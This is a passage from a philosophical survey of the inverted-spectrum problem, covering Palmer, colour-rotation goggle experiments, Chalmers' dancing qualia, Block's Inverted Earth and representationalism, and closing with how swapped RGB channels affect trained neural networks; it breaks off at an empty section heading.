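The cause of a change can also be evidence of what changed. Palmer imagines a drug called "invertacillin", which exchanges the light-sensitive pigments in two types of cone. If it exchanged those in the medium- and long-wavelength cones, people who took it would presumably report that blood looked green and grass looked red. Palmer assumes that the drug works fairly quickly and does not affect long-term memories of objects' colours or the links between experiences and colour names. These assumptions are reasonable for a drug that acts only in the eye, and they exclude the rival account, which requires both the memories and those links to change.

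Palmer claims that testing one person for a colour swap can reveal more than comparing different people, because even a swap that preserved the whole structure of colour space seems easy to detect within one person.

A swap within one person is also easier to detect statistically. An inverted man's scores can fall within the normal range for other people, but if the experimenter also tested him before he took the drug, enough trials will reveal any change from his earlier scores.

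According to Palmer, the reports would indicate to the experimenter that the red–green dimension had reversed, but not what blood looked like to that person before or after. He then imagines finding people whose biology naturally matches the drug's effects. An ordinary person could take the drug to find out how the world looks to those people. That inference assumes that experience depends on ordinary biology and that scientists have identified every relevant difference. Palmer rates the chances of carrying out the project as "vanishingly small".

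We might be wrong to infer which colours someone sees from their pigments alone. If the brain learns early in life which cones are which, an adult who took the drug could see tomatoes as green while someone born with the same swapped pigments saw them as red.

### Living with rotated colours

Researchers have no such drug, but they can change colours electronically. *Visual Adaptation to a Remapped Spectrum* (Grush, Jaswal and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment in which a camera on a bicycle helmet sent video to a laptop, which rotated the hues by 120° and sent the result to sealed goggles. Green things looked red, red things blue and blue things green. The two subjects, RG and JK, were both investigators in the study. RG wore the equipment for several sessions of several hours a day for a week. JK saw only rotated colour for six days, sleeping in a blindfold and showering in the dark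 with his eyes closed.

The investigators wanted to know whether tomatoes would start to look red again to the two men. The tomatoes did not, and both men kept seeing stop signs as blue and broccoli as red.

Colour constancy, the tendency of an object to keep its apparent colour as the lighting changes, did adapt. At first, turning on an office light changed the hue of everything in the room, and a wooden block seemed to change colour as RG turned it in his hand. Within days, both men saw stable colours through the goggles. When JK took his off, ordinary colours were unstable for a few hours, and he spent several minutes flicking a light switch to watch the room change.

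Both men came to use colour words easily, but they kept translating. When asked for the green block, they could quickly pick up the one that looked red, but the translation still felt like an active step. JK also took a Stroop test, which measures how much a printed colour word interferes with naming the colour of its ink. His results showed no significant adaptation.

Their tastes adapted more. The two men rated pictures of food and of women before the rotation, at its start and near its end. The table gives their average ratings, measured in standard deviations from each man's starting average.

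| Pictures | Before | At the start | Near the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishes they had rated highly | 1.06 | −2.06 | −0.41 |
| Dishes they had rated low | −1.23 | −2.12 | −1.06 |
| Women they had rated highly | 1.07 | 0.23 | 0.92 |
| Women they had rated low | −1.49 | −1.30 | −1.44 |

The food regained much of its appeal while its colours still looked wrong. A believer in qualities can say what Chase claims of his coffee, that the quality stayed the same and the reaction to it changed. Grush and colleagues point out that Dennett could describe the men as partway towards adapting, since on his view adaptation can only be a change in reactions.

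Late in the six days, JK twice panicked because everything suddenly looked normal and he thought the equipment had stopped rotating colours. Each time he looked at his hands, saw that they were purplish, as they should be under rotation, and calmed down. His hands still looked purple to him, but this no longer seemed strange. If he had also forgotten how hands used to look, he would have reached step 3 of the argument.

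A further test suggests that his memory was starting to shift. When people adjust a picture of a banana until it looks grey, they usually make it slightly bluish, apparently because they expect bananas to be yellow and overcorrect. Averaged over several familiar objects, JK overcorrected by about 3.5% of full saturation before the rotation and about 0.5% afterwards. The change extended to objects he hadn't seen during the six days, such as fire engines, so it wasn't just due to getting used to particular things. The old associations may have been weakening, or new ones may have been forming.

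The experiment also tested the philosopher Alva Noë's idea that experiencing a colour depends on practical knowledge of how its appearance changes with movement and lighting. If so, tomatoes should look red again once a person has learned the new patterns. The return of constancy fits this theory better than the failure of red to return. But six days may be too short, and Mroczko-Wąsowicz, in *What Can Sensorimotor Enactivism Learn from Studies on Phenomenal Adaptation*, calls the results "far from conclusive". The results also don't refute Cole's prediction, which applies only after full adjustment, because both men were still translating.

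The rotation was not a symmetry of colour space. It turned yellow, which most people count as unmixed, into a reddish purple, so it changed relations among present colours as well as their relations to remembered ones. An earlier experiment came closer to one of Palmer's three inversions. Discover's *The Vision Thing* describes how the vision researcher Stuart Anstis spent three days wearing goggles that exchanged light with dark and colours with their complements, roughly reversing all three axes.

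Other studies have tinted the world without swapping its colours. *Visual mode switching learned through repeated adaptation to color* reports that the redness faded for 11 people as they wore red glasses for an hour at a time over five days. *A review of interactions between peripheral and foveal vision* describes someone who wore spectacles with a blue left half and a yellow right half for two months. After ten days, the colour changed much less when the wearer's eyes moved between the halves, but it still changed visibly when the head moved and the eyes stayed fixed. The brain can remove a tint by shifting what counts as neutral, but that would not exchange red with green, so we can infer little from these results about whether a swap would wear off.

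### Dancing qualia

JK could tell that his colours had changed, but Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, considers a swap that nobody could notice even while it was happening. He uses it to argue that any two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same experiences. He starts by supposing that two such systems could have different experiences.

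1. Suppose that a silicon copy of my brain has the same functional organisation as mine but sees blue where I see red.
2. Imagine replacing my neurons with chips a tenth at a time. Somewhere in this series, two neighbouring systems must have significantly different experiences.
3. Take the earlier system of that pair, build the chips for the next tenth as a backup circuit, and install a switch between the circuit and the neurons it duplicates.
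4. Flipping the switch back and forth makes the experience change back and forth. But both circuits do the same job, so the person's other brain processes carry on as before, and he neither reports nor notices a change.

Chalmers finds it very implausible that someone's colour experiences could switch back and forth without the person noticing, so he rejects the supposition. The change would not need to be tiny. Munsell's circle has 40 steps between its principal blue and red, so even if the change were spread evenly over the ten replacements, each would shift the colour by four steps.

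In *Let's Dance!*, van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima argue that Chalmers equivocates and that nobody can close the gap this leaves. One possible gap is between a change in experience and an experience of change. To experience a change, a person has to compare the present with at least the last moment. If recalling how something looked uses the same circuit as seeing it, flipping the switch also alters the recollection, so we should not expect the person to notice anything. This case belongs in the "both" row of the first table.

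Chalmers could propose a switch that affects only seeing. The memory trace would stay red while the tomato looked blue, but the mechanism that compares them would receive the same signals as before and detect no difference. This version is harder to accept, because the person would be wrong about a plain contrast between what he sees and what he remembers. Critics can still question how far to trust the person's judgement, because even if people are reliable about their experiences in ordinary life, they may not be after part of their brain has been replaced.

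### Comparing qualities between people

Some philosophers accept that one person's colour experiences could swap overnight, but think it makes no sense to say that two people's experiences are the same or different in quality. Shoemaker calls this the Frege-Schlick view, after Gottlob Frege and Moritz Schlick. Schlick was a logical positivist. The logical positivists held that a claim nobody could verify has no meaning, and they sometimes used the inverted spectrum as an example.

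Robert Stalnaker's defence of the view is more interesting, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It can hold that two of my experiences are alike because of a relation between states of a single mind, which shows up in how I recognise and remember things, and that no corresponding relation connects my experiences with yours. It need not say that differences between people are hidden. Economists often treat preferences similarly, ranking what one person wants without assuming that two people's satisfactions have a common scale.

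Tomatoes look red to most people, so different people's experiences have looking red in common. A defender of the Frege-Schlick view must therefore deny that the quality of my experience when I see a tomato is simply the property of being an experience of something's looking red.

Shoemaker replies by extending the overnight case. Suppose that Ann's red and green change places on Sunday night and Ben's do not. If tomatoes looked the same to both of them on Sunday, they look different to Ann than to Ben on Monday, so the two people differ on at least one of the days. If they can differ for a day, it is hard to see why they couldn't differ for life. Block argued in 2007 that anyone who accepts the swap Wittgenstein accepted can't dismiss differences between people as nonsense.

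The argument about Ann and Ben assumes that on Sunday their colour experiences were either alike or not. The Frege-Schlick view denies this, so its defenders can accept that Ann's experience changed while refusing to say that it matched Ben's before or after the change.

Physical duplicates are a harder case for defenders of the Frege-Schlick view. Palmer finds it highly plausible that two clones with identical nervous systems would have the same colour experiences, although neither could confirm it. Shoemaker's approach supports this, because he takes qualities to have a physical basis that two people could share. On the Frege-Schlick view, even the claim that the clones have the same experiences makes no sense.

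Structural individuation is less sweeping than the Frege-Schlick view. Its strict version agrees with that view only for a symmetrical colour space, and then only about the colours that a symmetry maps to other colours.

### Relations across time

If physical duplicates must have the same qualities, then one person must have the same qualities whenever he is in the same physical state. Schoettle (2009) challenges this with a case in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Inverted Spectrum*. Every morning at eight, aliens tamper with the nerves between the eyes and brain of a man called Perry, swapping the signals for blue with those for yellow, and the signals for red with those for green. Perry has lived like this for so long that no colour has any lasting associations for him. He speaks only of "the color of the sky today" or "the color of bananas yesterday". Every morning he says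 that the colours of things have switched again.

The colour-processing part of Perry's brain is a column of magnets. New signals set the magnets at the top, then pass down the column as memories, and each magnet is compared with an earlier one. The rest of the brain receives only the results, "same" or "different". When the aliens turn the column 180° and reconnect it, all the comparisons between new signals and old memories are reversed. But Schoettle designs the parts so symmetrically that the same physical description fits Perry and his surroundings equally well every day.

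Perry can also pass a test. If he sees a red card before the aliens arrive, and another red card and a green one afterwards, he groups the first red card with the green one. Schoettle argues that Perry is right to say the sky looks different from yesterday, because tampering with his nerves leaves his brain in the same state as moving him to Inverted Earth, a planet with inverted colours, where his perceptions would clearly change.

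Someone who thinks that the brain's present state determines each quality has to disagree. If Perry's brain is in the same state on both mornings, the sky looks the same to him on both, and he is wrong every day. Schoettle concludes instead that similarity and difference are more basic than the colours themselves. On this view, judging that something is blue means judging that it matches other things one classifies as blue, and there is no further fact about what blue is.

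This gives a structuralist an answer to the overnight swap. In the symmetrical seven-colour space, exchanging red with green preserves every distance among the man's colours today. But his experiences of a tomato yesterday and today, which would be at distance 0 without the swap, are at distance 2 with it. If the structure includes experiences at different times, a swap that begins overnight is not an automorphism, so it is unsurprising that he notices it. Only a swap of all his colours throughout his life preserves the whole structure, and the structuralist can say that such a swap changes nothing. The overnight case adds no support to the argument from symmetry, because it changes the distances between earlier and later experiences.

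The structuralist still has to say what this relation across time is. It might be a match between present experience and a stored trace. If so, the "experience only" and "memory only" rows of the table describe the same case in different words, and Dennett is right that there is nothing further to know. Alternatively, it might hold between the experiences themselves, so that a memory of the earlier experience can be wrong. The two rows then describe different cases, but in a symmetrical space it is hard to see what makes today's tomato quality the same as yesterday's red and not yesterday's green. A continuous causal history might determine which it is, though that goes beyond the relations of similarity and discrimination that Clark and Rosenthal use.

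If colour space is asymmetrical, the positions of the qualities in it determine whether a man's red and green have swapped overnight, whatever he remembers. Suppose green is slightly duller than red. If the quality that tomatoes produce in him this morning is the duller of the two, it is the quality that green things produced in him yesterday.

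## Inverted Earth and relations to things outside the perceiver

If a person's colour space has an exact red–green symmetry, the relations among their colour qualities don't determine which of two positions is red. Relations to things outside the person might, because tomatoes produce one of the two qualities and grass produces the other, and their surfaces differ physically.

Such ties would be enough to rule out every automorphism except the trivial one. Take the seven-colour space in which green is as vivid as red, and add one sample of each colour, the physical differences among the samples, and the relation "sample s produces quality q". No two samples reflect light in the same way, so an automorphism σ of the enlarged structure must map each sample to itself. If s produces q, then σ(s) produces σ(q), and because σ(s) is s, s also produces σ(q). Each sample produces only one quality,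 so σ(q) is q. The same reasoning works for a perfect colour circle.

Rosenthal uses a relation of this kind when he describes red as the quality that enables people to pick out red things. But a person's relations to outside things can change while the person stays the same, and a thought experiment called Inverted Earth illustrates what might follow from such a change.

### The planet and the lenses

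Block's *Inverted Earth* (1990) describes a planet where everything has the complementary colour of its counterpart on Earth. The sky is yellow, grass is red and fire hydrants are green, though snow is still white and coal still black. The residents' colour words are also switched, so they truthfully call their yellow sky "blue", which means yellow in their language. A paint shop on Earth filling their order for "green" paint would have to send red.

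1. Scientists drug a woman on Earth, put colour-inverting lenses in her eyes and change her body's pigments so that her feet won't give her a shock. They take her to Inverted Earth, where she replaces a counterpart whose life matched hers in everything except the colours of things.
2. She wakes up and notices no difference. The lenses cancel out the planet's colours, so the yellow sky looks blue to her, and everyone around her calls it "blue". Her brain may be in exactly the state it would have been in at home.
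3. On her first day she is wrong about the sky. When she thinks that it is as blue as ever, she still means blue.
4. Over the years, her thoughts come to be about the colours that actually surround her. Block borrows an analogy from Martin Davies, in which someone who can recognise Margaret Thatcher meets Thatcher's double on the new planet. At first the thought "That's Thatcher" is a mistake, but eventually it becomes a thought about the double, and true. After 50 years the traveller uses "red" to mean green, just as her neighbours do.

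Some critics objected to step 4, arguing that a woman who doesn't know she has moved can't have decided to follow the customs of her new community. In 1996 Block changed the story so that she travels knowingly and chooses to adopt the local language.

*On the Correct Treatment of Inverted Earth* (Bartlett, 2008) traces the idea of Inverted Earth not to Block but to a 1982 paper by Gilbert Harman, who reached the opposite conclusion to Block's. Harman thought that once someone on Inverted Earth had fully adapted to the lenses, the sky would look orange to them, even though the same brain state makes the sky look blue to people on Earth.

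Block says the Inverted Earth story reverses the usual inverted spectrum. The table compares Invert with Nonvert, and the traveller after 50 years with her earlier self.

| | Ordinary inversion | Inverted Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Colours of objects | the same | reversed |
| Internal state when looking at the sky | different | the same |
| Quality the sky produces | different | the same |
| What colour thoughts are about | the same | reversed |

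If the scientists had inserted the lenses and left her on Earth, she would have had an ordinary overnight swap. Because they also moved her, the sky looks the same to her as before, so she has no change to be confused about and no colour words to relearn. Block's story therefore avoids the doubts about memory that arise in the overnight case.

### Causes outside the skin

Block distinguishes two kinds of causal role that functionalists might use to define an experience. A "long-arm" role includes things outside the body, which a "short-arm" role leaves out. On the long-arm theory, an experience has the quality of red if and only if red things cause it in the right circumstances and the person uses it properly in thinking about and dealing with red things. After 50 years on Inverted Earth, the traveller's experiences of red grass meet these conditions. If those experiences still have the quality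 of green, the long-arm theory is false.

Short-arm theories escape this argument, since nothing inside her body need have changed. Ross explains that Clark's theory is short-arm because Clark thinks the same stimulus can produce different colour experiences in different people. But short-arm theories are the ones that ordinary inversion threatens if colour space has a symmetry.

The long-arm functionalist can appeal to the irregular shape of human colour space. The planet's recolouring leaves white unchanged and replaces every hue with its complement, so it resembles Locke's half-turn, which is not a symmetry of that space. This doesn't by itself undermine step 2, because the lenses only have to reverse the recolouring. They could do that whether or not the recolouring was regular, provided that it never gave two different colours the same replacement.

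If the traveller's neighbours have ordinary human eyes, she will disagree with them about some colour comparisons. They will say that a vivid yellow card is more like white paper than a vivid blue one is, while she will choose the blue card, as Invert does after a half-turn. So the state that yellow things now cause in her plays a different role from the one they caused in her on Earth. A functionalist who includes such comparisons in the role can deny that her experiences have simply exchanged roles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says more generally that a biologically possible traveller's functional organisation would certainly change in some respects.

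Swapping black and white as well would fix the comparison with the paper but create a worse problem, because the lenses would have to turn darkness into brightness. When someone switched off the lamp at night, the room would look dazzlingly white to her.

Block answers, as he does for ordinary inversion, that there could be people very like us whose physiology doesn't get in the way. The seven-colour space with the vivid green suits this answer. If the planet exchanges only red and green, and everybody on it has that colour space, the traveller and her neighbours agree about every comparison, and the two experiences exchange roles exactly. An objection in the encyclopedia is that if the argument needs imaginary creatures, it could use zombies instead, meaning functional duplicates of conscious people who have no experiences at all. That may be a fair complaint about functionalism, but zombies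 wouldn't help here, because they raise the question of which creatures have qualities, not the question at issue, which is what makes a quality the one it is.

### What experiences represent

Block also uses the story against representationalism, the view that what an experience represents determines its quality. On the simplest version of this view, an experience has the quality of blue if and only if it represents something as blue. That version is false if the traveller's experience now represents the sky as yellow but still has the quality of blue.

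A more cautious representationalist claims only that two experiences that represent the same thing must have the same quality. Michael Tye and Brian McLaughlin pointed out that comparing the two skies does not refute this claim, since those experiences have the same quality but represent different colours. Bartlett reports that Fiona Macpherson answered with a different comparison. The woman's experience of a tomato on Earth and her later experience of grass on Inverted Earth both represent something red, but the tomato looked red to her and the grass looked green.

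The shape of colour space matters much less to the Inverted Earth argument. The two experiences need to represent the same colour and differ in quality, but they don't need to play the same role in every comparison the traveller makes. A representationalist therefore can't answer the argument by pointing out that the traveller disagrees with her neighbours about the white paper.

The argument brings out a conflict between three claims that many philosophers find attractive: that what an experience represents depends partly on the perceiver's surroundings, that what it represents fixes its quality, and that perfect physical duplicates must have experiences with the same qualities. According to the encyclopedia, Chalmers rejects the claim about surroundings and Fred Dretske rejects the claim about duplicates. Block rejects the second claim, which is representationalism.

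Shoemaker tries to keep representationalism by holding that experiences represent "appearance properties" as well as colours. A tomato looks red to both Invert and Nonvert, but it appears to each of them to have a different appearance property. On this view, the traveller's experience of the sky comes to represent a different colour but still represents the same appearance property. But in one version of the theory, appearance properties include an object's dispositions to produce certain experiences in certain perceivers. We would then need to know which quality an experience had before we could say which appearance property it represented, so these properties can't settle which of two symmetrical qualities is red.

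### Replies from evolutionary history

Dretske denies that the content of her experience shifts. On his view, an experience represents whatever it indicates when the visual system works as it evolved to. Moving to another planet doesn't change the environment in which her ancestors evolved, so the state the sky produces in her still represents blue. Tye eventually adopted a mixed theory, which also implies that the content of the traveller's experience stays the same.

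This gives the intuitive answer about how the sky looks, but it makes her wrong about the colour of almost everything she sees for the rest of her life, however well she uses those colours to find ripe fruit. She can still speak truly if her words mean what her neighbours' words mean, but then her words and perceptions disagree. Alternatively, her words and beliefs might take their content from her perceptions, so that none of them shift. Macpherson thought this would involve a potentially radical break with externalism, the view that what people think and mean depends partly on their surroundings. Speaks replies in a handout, *inverted earth* (2009), that externalists claimed only that some contents depend on surroundings. That seems right, but *Spectrum inversion as a challenge to intentionalism* (Speaks 2007) raises another difficulty, which is that it isn't obvious how to hold her meanings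 fixed without also implying that colour-blind people mean something different by colour words.

The appeal to evolution also has a surprising consequence for a species born with inverting lenses. Bain, in *Color, Externalism, and Switch Cases*, imagines people exactly like us except for an extra millimetre of cornea that is identical to an inverting lens. They evolved in an undiscovered region of the Earth, among the same colours as we did. A tomato puts them in the brain state that grass produces in us, and in their ancestors that state indicated red. So Dretske should say that tomatoes look red to them. But if the sky still looks the same to the traveller because her brain state is the same, it is strange that the same brain state should go with a different look in these people than in us.

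### Could her colours change without her noticing?

The other way to save representationalism is to agree with Harman that the qualities of her experiences change along with what they represent. Tye and William Lycan explored this reply, although neither fully committed to it. The obvious problem is that she never notices a change. They suggested that her memories would shift too. By the time tomatoes looked green to her, she would remember them as having always looked green.

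Bartlett argues that this shows at most that the traveller would miss a change in her qualities, and gives no reason to think that they change. Lycan suggests that the change is too gradual to notice, and Tye that people rebuild remembered images using their present concepts, but neither suggestion gives a reason to think that the change happens. Both also make her failure to notice depend on human limitations. Bartlett imagines a traveller called Kay, whose improved visual system can detect the gradual change. If Kay remarks that tomatoes look different from how they used to, something in her body must have changed to make her say so, and that bodily change could explain the new look without reference to the planet.

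A gradual change is hard to describe. Speaks asks what would come between the look of blue and the look of yellow, and whether the sky would look green for a while. The geometry of the colour solid makes the problem worse. If each colour moved straight through the solid towards its complement, all the hues would be grey halfway through. In the simplified solid, the most saturated red and green would be the same grey, although the traveller could still sort tomatoes from grass without hesitation. If the colours moved around the hue circle instead, the sky would look red or green halfway through, and nothing on the planet favours one direction over the other. Tye abandoned the theory because of this problem, but it did not trouble Lycan.

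Bartlett concludes that nobody has given an independent reason to believe that the qualities of the traveller's experience would change. An externalist might look for one in how well externalism explains ordinary perception. Ross argues this way for a related view, which he also used against Palmer.

### Ross's reply to Palmer

Palmer holds that if colour space has symmetries, there can be colour transformations that nobody could detect from how people function. Ross (1999) replies in *An externalist approach to understanding color experience* that this assumes phenomenal internalism, the view that a perceiver's internal physical state fixes the character of experience. Phenomenal externalists hold that physical properties of the surroundings help to fix that character. If they are right, a symmetrical colour space is not enough for an undetectable inversion. The quality Invert experiences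 on seeing a tomato may be in a position that relations among qualities can't distinguish from that of green, but it may still be red because a red surface produces it.

Ross is right that the step from symmetry to inversion needs a further premise, but rejecting that premise means accepting that two people with identical brains could see different colours. The traveller and a twin who stayed at home are like Palmer's clones, yet an externalist who ties the quality of experience to present surroundings must say they see the sky differently. Ross later argued in *Phenomenal Externalism's Explanatory Power* that externalism is preferable because it explains more. Jakab (2001) argued from empirical evidence in *Color experience* that what sensory experiences represent about the world does not in general determine how they feel.

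### Does accurate perception limit how things look?

Some attempts to fix the quality of an experience by reference to the outside world rely on accuracy. If only one quality were suitable for seeing a red surface as it really is, everyone who saw that surface accurately would have an experience with that quality. Heine (2025), in *Against Character Constraints*, rejects all such limits. Her principle, Full Permissibility, is that for any set of visible objects and any visual character, some possible creature could accurately perceive exactly those objects through an experience with that character. She says that this principle conflicts with almost all contemporary theories of perception.

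Heine starts with a case few would dispute, in which two people look at the same three sides of a white cube, one from closer than the other. Their experiences differ though both are accurate, so the cube alone doesn't determine what an accurate experience of it must be like. Some philosophers say that the same properties look different from different places. Others, including representationalists, can say that the two people perceive different properties, such as the cube's relation to each of them. Heine argues that either explanation could extend to much larger differences in experience, and that anyone who wants to limit it needs a principle for where to set the limit.

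She then describes two simple species, the Normals and the Weirds, whose eyes track the width of a black triangular block equally well. Normals see the block as a human would. Weirds see only a uniform grey, which approaches white as the block narrows and black as it widens. This is much harder to accept than a colour swap, and many philosophers have concluded that the spatial character of experience is specially suited to the shapes of things. Heine thinks that an inversion of shape is hard to imagine because the relations between how shapes look and how they feel are complicated.

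If Heine is right, the traveller can see the yellow sky accurately while it still looks blue to her, and Invert can see tomatoes accurately while they look green. The qualities of their experiences would not have to change for them to see colours accurately.

But Full Permissibility concerns one scene and one experience at a time. A perceiver who tells seven colours apart needs seven different qualities, and one who sees that orange resembles red more than green does may need qualities with matching similarities. So the world could limit the structure of a perceiver's whole set of qualities without limiting which quality goes with which surface. This suits a structuralist who wants to rely on relations among qualities, but it does not break any symmetry in those relations.

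### The choice for structural individuation

A defender of structural individuation must decide whether a quality's position includes its relations to stimuli. If it does, a symmetry among the qualities no longer matters, but how things look to the traveller depends on which relations count. Suppose again that Inverted Earth swaps only red and green, and that everyone has the symmetrical seven-colour space. The table shows how red grass looks to the traveller, and how a tomato looks to a man on Earth whose red and green signals have been crossed since birth.

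| What settles which quality is red | Grass, first day | Grass, after 50 years | Tomato, crossed from birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| What produces the quality now | red | red | red |
| What has usually produced it in this person | green | red | red |
| What produced the same brain state in the person's ancestors | green | green | green |
| The brain state itself | green | green | green |
| Relations among qualities only | as grass did at home | as grass did at home | no fact |

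If the qualities of her experiences depend on their present causes, red and green change places as soon as she opens her eyes on the new planet. If they depend on their usual causes, the change comes later. Either way, she notices nothing. She could then fly home, have the lenses removed and go through a second exchange, again without noticing. On both views, the distances among the colours she experiences at any one time never change. Rosenthal can accept this more easily than most, because he already separates the quality of an experience from how it seems to the person who has it. Accepting it is much harder for anyone who wants qualities to explain how things seem.

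If the quality of a colour experience depends on what caused such experiences in the perceiver's ancestors, the traveller's qualities stay constant and the symmetry is still broken. But how grass looks to her then depends on events long before she was born. The proposal also fails to cover a creature without ancestors, such as a duplicate of her that formed by chance in a swamp. The duplicate's red and green would be as interchangeable as before.

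An account based on brain states gives the same results without appealing to history. According to Ross, Shoemaker proposes something like this, with functional relations accounting for the similarities among colour experiences and properties of the brain accounting for their individual qualities. Ross reports the objection that describing a brain property no more explains why red looks as it does than describing causal relations would. Whether or not the objection succeeds, a structuralist who accepts the proposal concedes that something other than relations makes red the quality it is.

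The remaining option is to exclude relations to things outside the perceiver from the structure. The traveller's qualities then stay the same, provided that the structure includes similarities between her earlier and later experiences. But there is then no fact about whether tomatoes look the same to the man with crossed signals as they do to other people.

A structuralist might hope to use stimuli only to pick out qualities. We can identify the astronaut Eugene Cernan as the last man to walk on the Moon, but he would have been the same man if he had never gone. In the same way, "the quality that tomatoes produce in Nonvert" could pick out one of two symmetrical qualities even if its link to tomatoes is not part of what makes it that quality. This works within one person, but it doesn't tell us whether tomatoes produce the same quality in Invert, because the relations that do make it that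 quality, on this proposal, fit both qualities equally well.

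## Swapped colour channels in machine vision

A neural network receives a digital photograph as three grids of numbers, called channels, which give the amounts of red, green and blue light at each pixel. Some software stores the channels in the order red, green, blue (RGB) and some in the order blue, green, red (BGR). Confusing the two orders is a common bug that swaps the red and blue channels. The picture keeps its shapes and greys, but red objects such as tomatoes turn blue. An experimenter can also swap the channels on purpose and then inspect every internal state of the network, which nobody can do with the traveller to Inverted Earth.

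Three colour channels have six possible orders. If each channel runs from 0 to 1, every colour is a point in a cube, and reordering the channels preserves all distances between the points. Exchanging red with green leaves yellow, blue and the greys unchanged, so it resembles Palmer's red–green reversal. But a screen's pure green looks much lighter than its pure red, so the exchange isn't a symmetry of human colour space. Moving all three channels round by one place can turn green into red, red into blue and blue into green, as the goggles of Grush and colleagues did.

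The experiments below can show only how a network's internal states relate to one another and to light, and how swapping colour channels affects those relations. They do not show that a network has experiences.

### Swapping the inputs of a trained network

*ML-EXray* (2021), which describes a tool for finding bugs in phone apps, reports that the wrong channel order lowered the accuracy of several image classifiers by 7–19%, while turning the picture on its side lowered it by 21–39%.

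These averages hide large differences between classes. Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested VGG16, an older classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They took the photographs it had classified correctly, moved the three colour channels round by one place in either direction, and counted how many it still got right.

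| Class | Correct before | Still correct, average of both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Redbone (a reddish hound) | 31 | 0% |
| Potpie | 28 | 0% |
| Orange (the fruit) | 35 | 1.4% |
| School bus | 42 | 8.3% |
| Minivan | 21 | 83.3% |
| Weimaraner (a grey gun dog) | 44 | 96.6% |
| Zebra | 47 | 100% |

The network lost at least three-quarters of its correct answers in 80 classes. American school buses are yellow, so they turned magenta in one order and cyan in the other, whereas minivans already come in many colours. The zebra's perfect score is less informative than it seems, because black, white and grey have equal amounts of red, green and blue, so reordering the channels hardly changes a zebra.

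Newer training methods have not removed the problem. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) rotated the hues of test photographs in steps of 36°. A standard network, ResNet-34, classified 73.9% of ordinary photographs correctly and 62.4% of greyscale ones. It averaged about 60.5% over the nine rotated versions, so wrong colours reduced its accuracy slightly more than removing colour did. A stronger training recipe raised its accuracy on ordinary photographs to 75.9%, but its average under rotation was only 64.0%.

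The loss depends on the images as well as the network. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) found that inverted hues were less of a challenge than changes in brightness or contrast for photographs of house numbers, which already come in many colours.

Vision-language models also make mistakes when colours change. *ColorBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 of them on questions whose answers didn't depend on colour, such as how many objects a picture contained. Each of the 493 pictures had nine recoloured versions, and a model got credit only if it answered correctly for the original and all nine. One of the smallest models, LLaVA-OV-0.5B, did this for 38.7% of the pictures, and the much larger InternVL2.5-26B for 83.0%. These scores overstate the effect of recolouring, because a model also lost credit for any picture it got wrong in its original colours.

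Engineers can make a network less sensitive to such changes, but it may lose the ability to tell colours apart. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) describes this happening to robot-control models trained for robustness to lighting. Training that varied brightness, contrast and saturation but kept hue fixed avoided the problem. A robot that ignored hue would be immune to a channel swap, but it couldn't follow an instruction to fetch the red block.

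When a vision-language model is asked what colours it is receiving, its answers depend partly on the colours objects usually have. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) reports that models did poorly when asked for the visible colour of objects in greyscale pictures, although the right answer was always grey. In *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), most models scored around 30% on the colours of objects in pictures with unusual colouring. A model might therefore call a banana yellow even after a channel swap had turned it cyan, so plain patches of colour would make a better test.

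Swapping a trained network's red and blue channels makes photographs of tomatoes produce the internal states that photographs of blue tomatoes used to produce. The network then resembles Wittgenstein's man on the first morning, before he has relearned any words, except that he remembers how tomatoes looked yesterday and complains. An ordinary classifier keeps no record of earlier pictures to compare with the present one, so the swap shows only in its mistakes.

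The network would make mistakes after the swap even if exchanging red with green preserved every relation among its internal states, because training attached its labels to the old arrangement. The mistakes therefore don't show that its colour space is asymmetrical. Locke's man makes no such mistakes because he learned his colour words with the inversion already in place.

### Swapping the weights as well

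An engineer can cancel the swap by changing the network's first layer. Each unit in that layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights and adds up the results. Let x be the three channel values of a pixel, and let W be a table of weights with a row for each unit and a column for each channel. Let P be the matrix that reorders the channels, so that the swapped pixel is Px. Replacing W with WP⁻¹ reorders the columns of weights to match, and the first layer then computes

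(WP⁻¹)(Px) = W(P⁻¹P)x = Wx.

For example, a unit with weights (2, −1, 0.5) receiving a reddish pixel (0.9, 0.2, 0.1) computes 1.8 − 0.2 + 0.05 = 1.65. Swapping the red and blue values in both the pixel and the weights gives (0.1, 0.2, 0.9) and (0.5, −1, 2), and the total is still 1.65.

In an image network, each unit of the first layer usually adds up such products over a small patch of pixels, and the equation holds for every pixel in the patch. *Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing* (Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues, 2018) gives the argument in this form. The second layer therefore receives the same numbers as before, as does the third, and so on to the output. The numbers can differ only by rounding errors, because the computer may add the products in a different order.

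The result also depends on how the program normalises the image. Many programs subtract an average from each channel and divide by a measure of that channel's spread, using different constants for red, green and blue. These constants must move with their channels, or the network will receive something other than Px. The network that Dwarakanath and colleagues tested uses one average and one spread for the whole image, which avoids this problem.

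The equation fits two physical situations. In one, the scene stays the same and only the order of the channels in the file changes. The tomato produces the same internal states as before, as it would in a person whose cone pigments had been swapped and whose nerves had been rewired to match. In the other, the file format stays the same, but things that used to reflect mostly red light now reflect mostly blue, and vice versa. The altered weights then act like the lenses in Block's *Inverted Earth*, so blue light produces the internal states that red light used to produce.

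When the world changes colour, the relations among the network's internal states stay the same, and only their links to wavelengths change. If the network had qualities, and internal relations fixed them, those qualities would therefore stay the same too. Someone who includes relations to stimuli in a quality's position could say instead that the network's red and blue had changed places. The case is not a problem for strict structural individuation, because the argument from symmetry needs two different qualities with the same pattern of relations, and here each internal state keeps its own place among the others.

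Asymmetry can't reveal this change from inside, because the equation holds for any weights, however irregular the colour space they produce. In this respect the network is a cleaner example than Block's traveller, who might disagree with her neighbours about which colours are alike. But it lacks the gradual change in what her thoughts are about, which causes most of the trouble for representationalism. A classifier's output "tomato" is a numbered position in a list, and its meaning seems to depend on the people who use it.

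### Retraining after a swap

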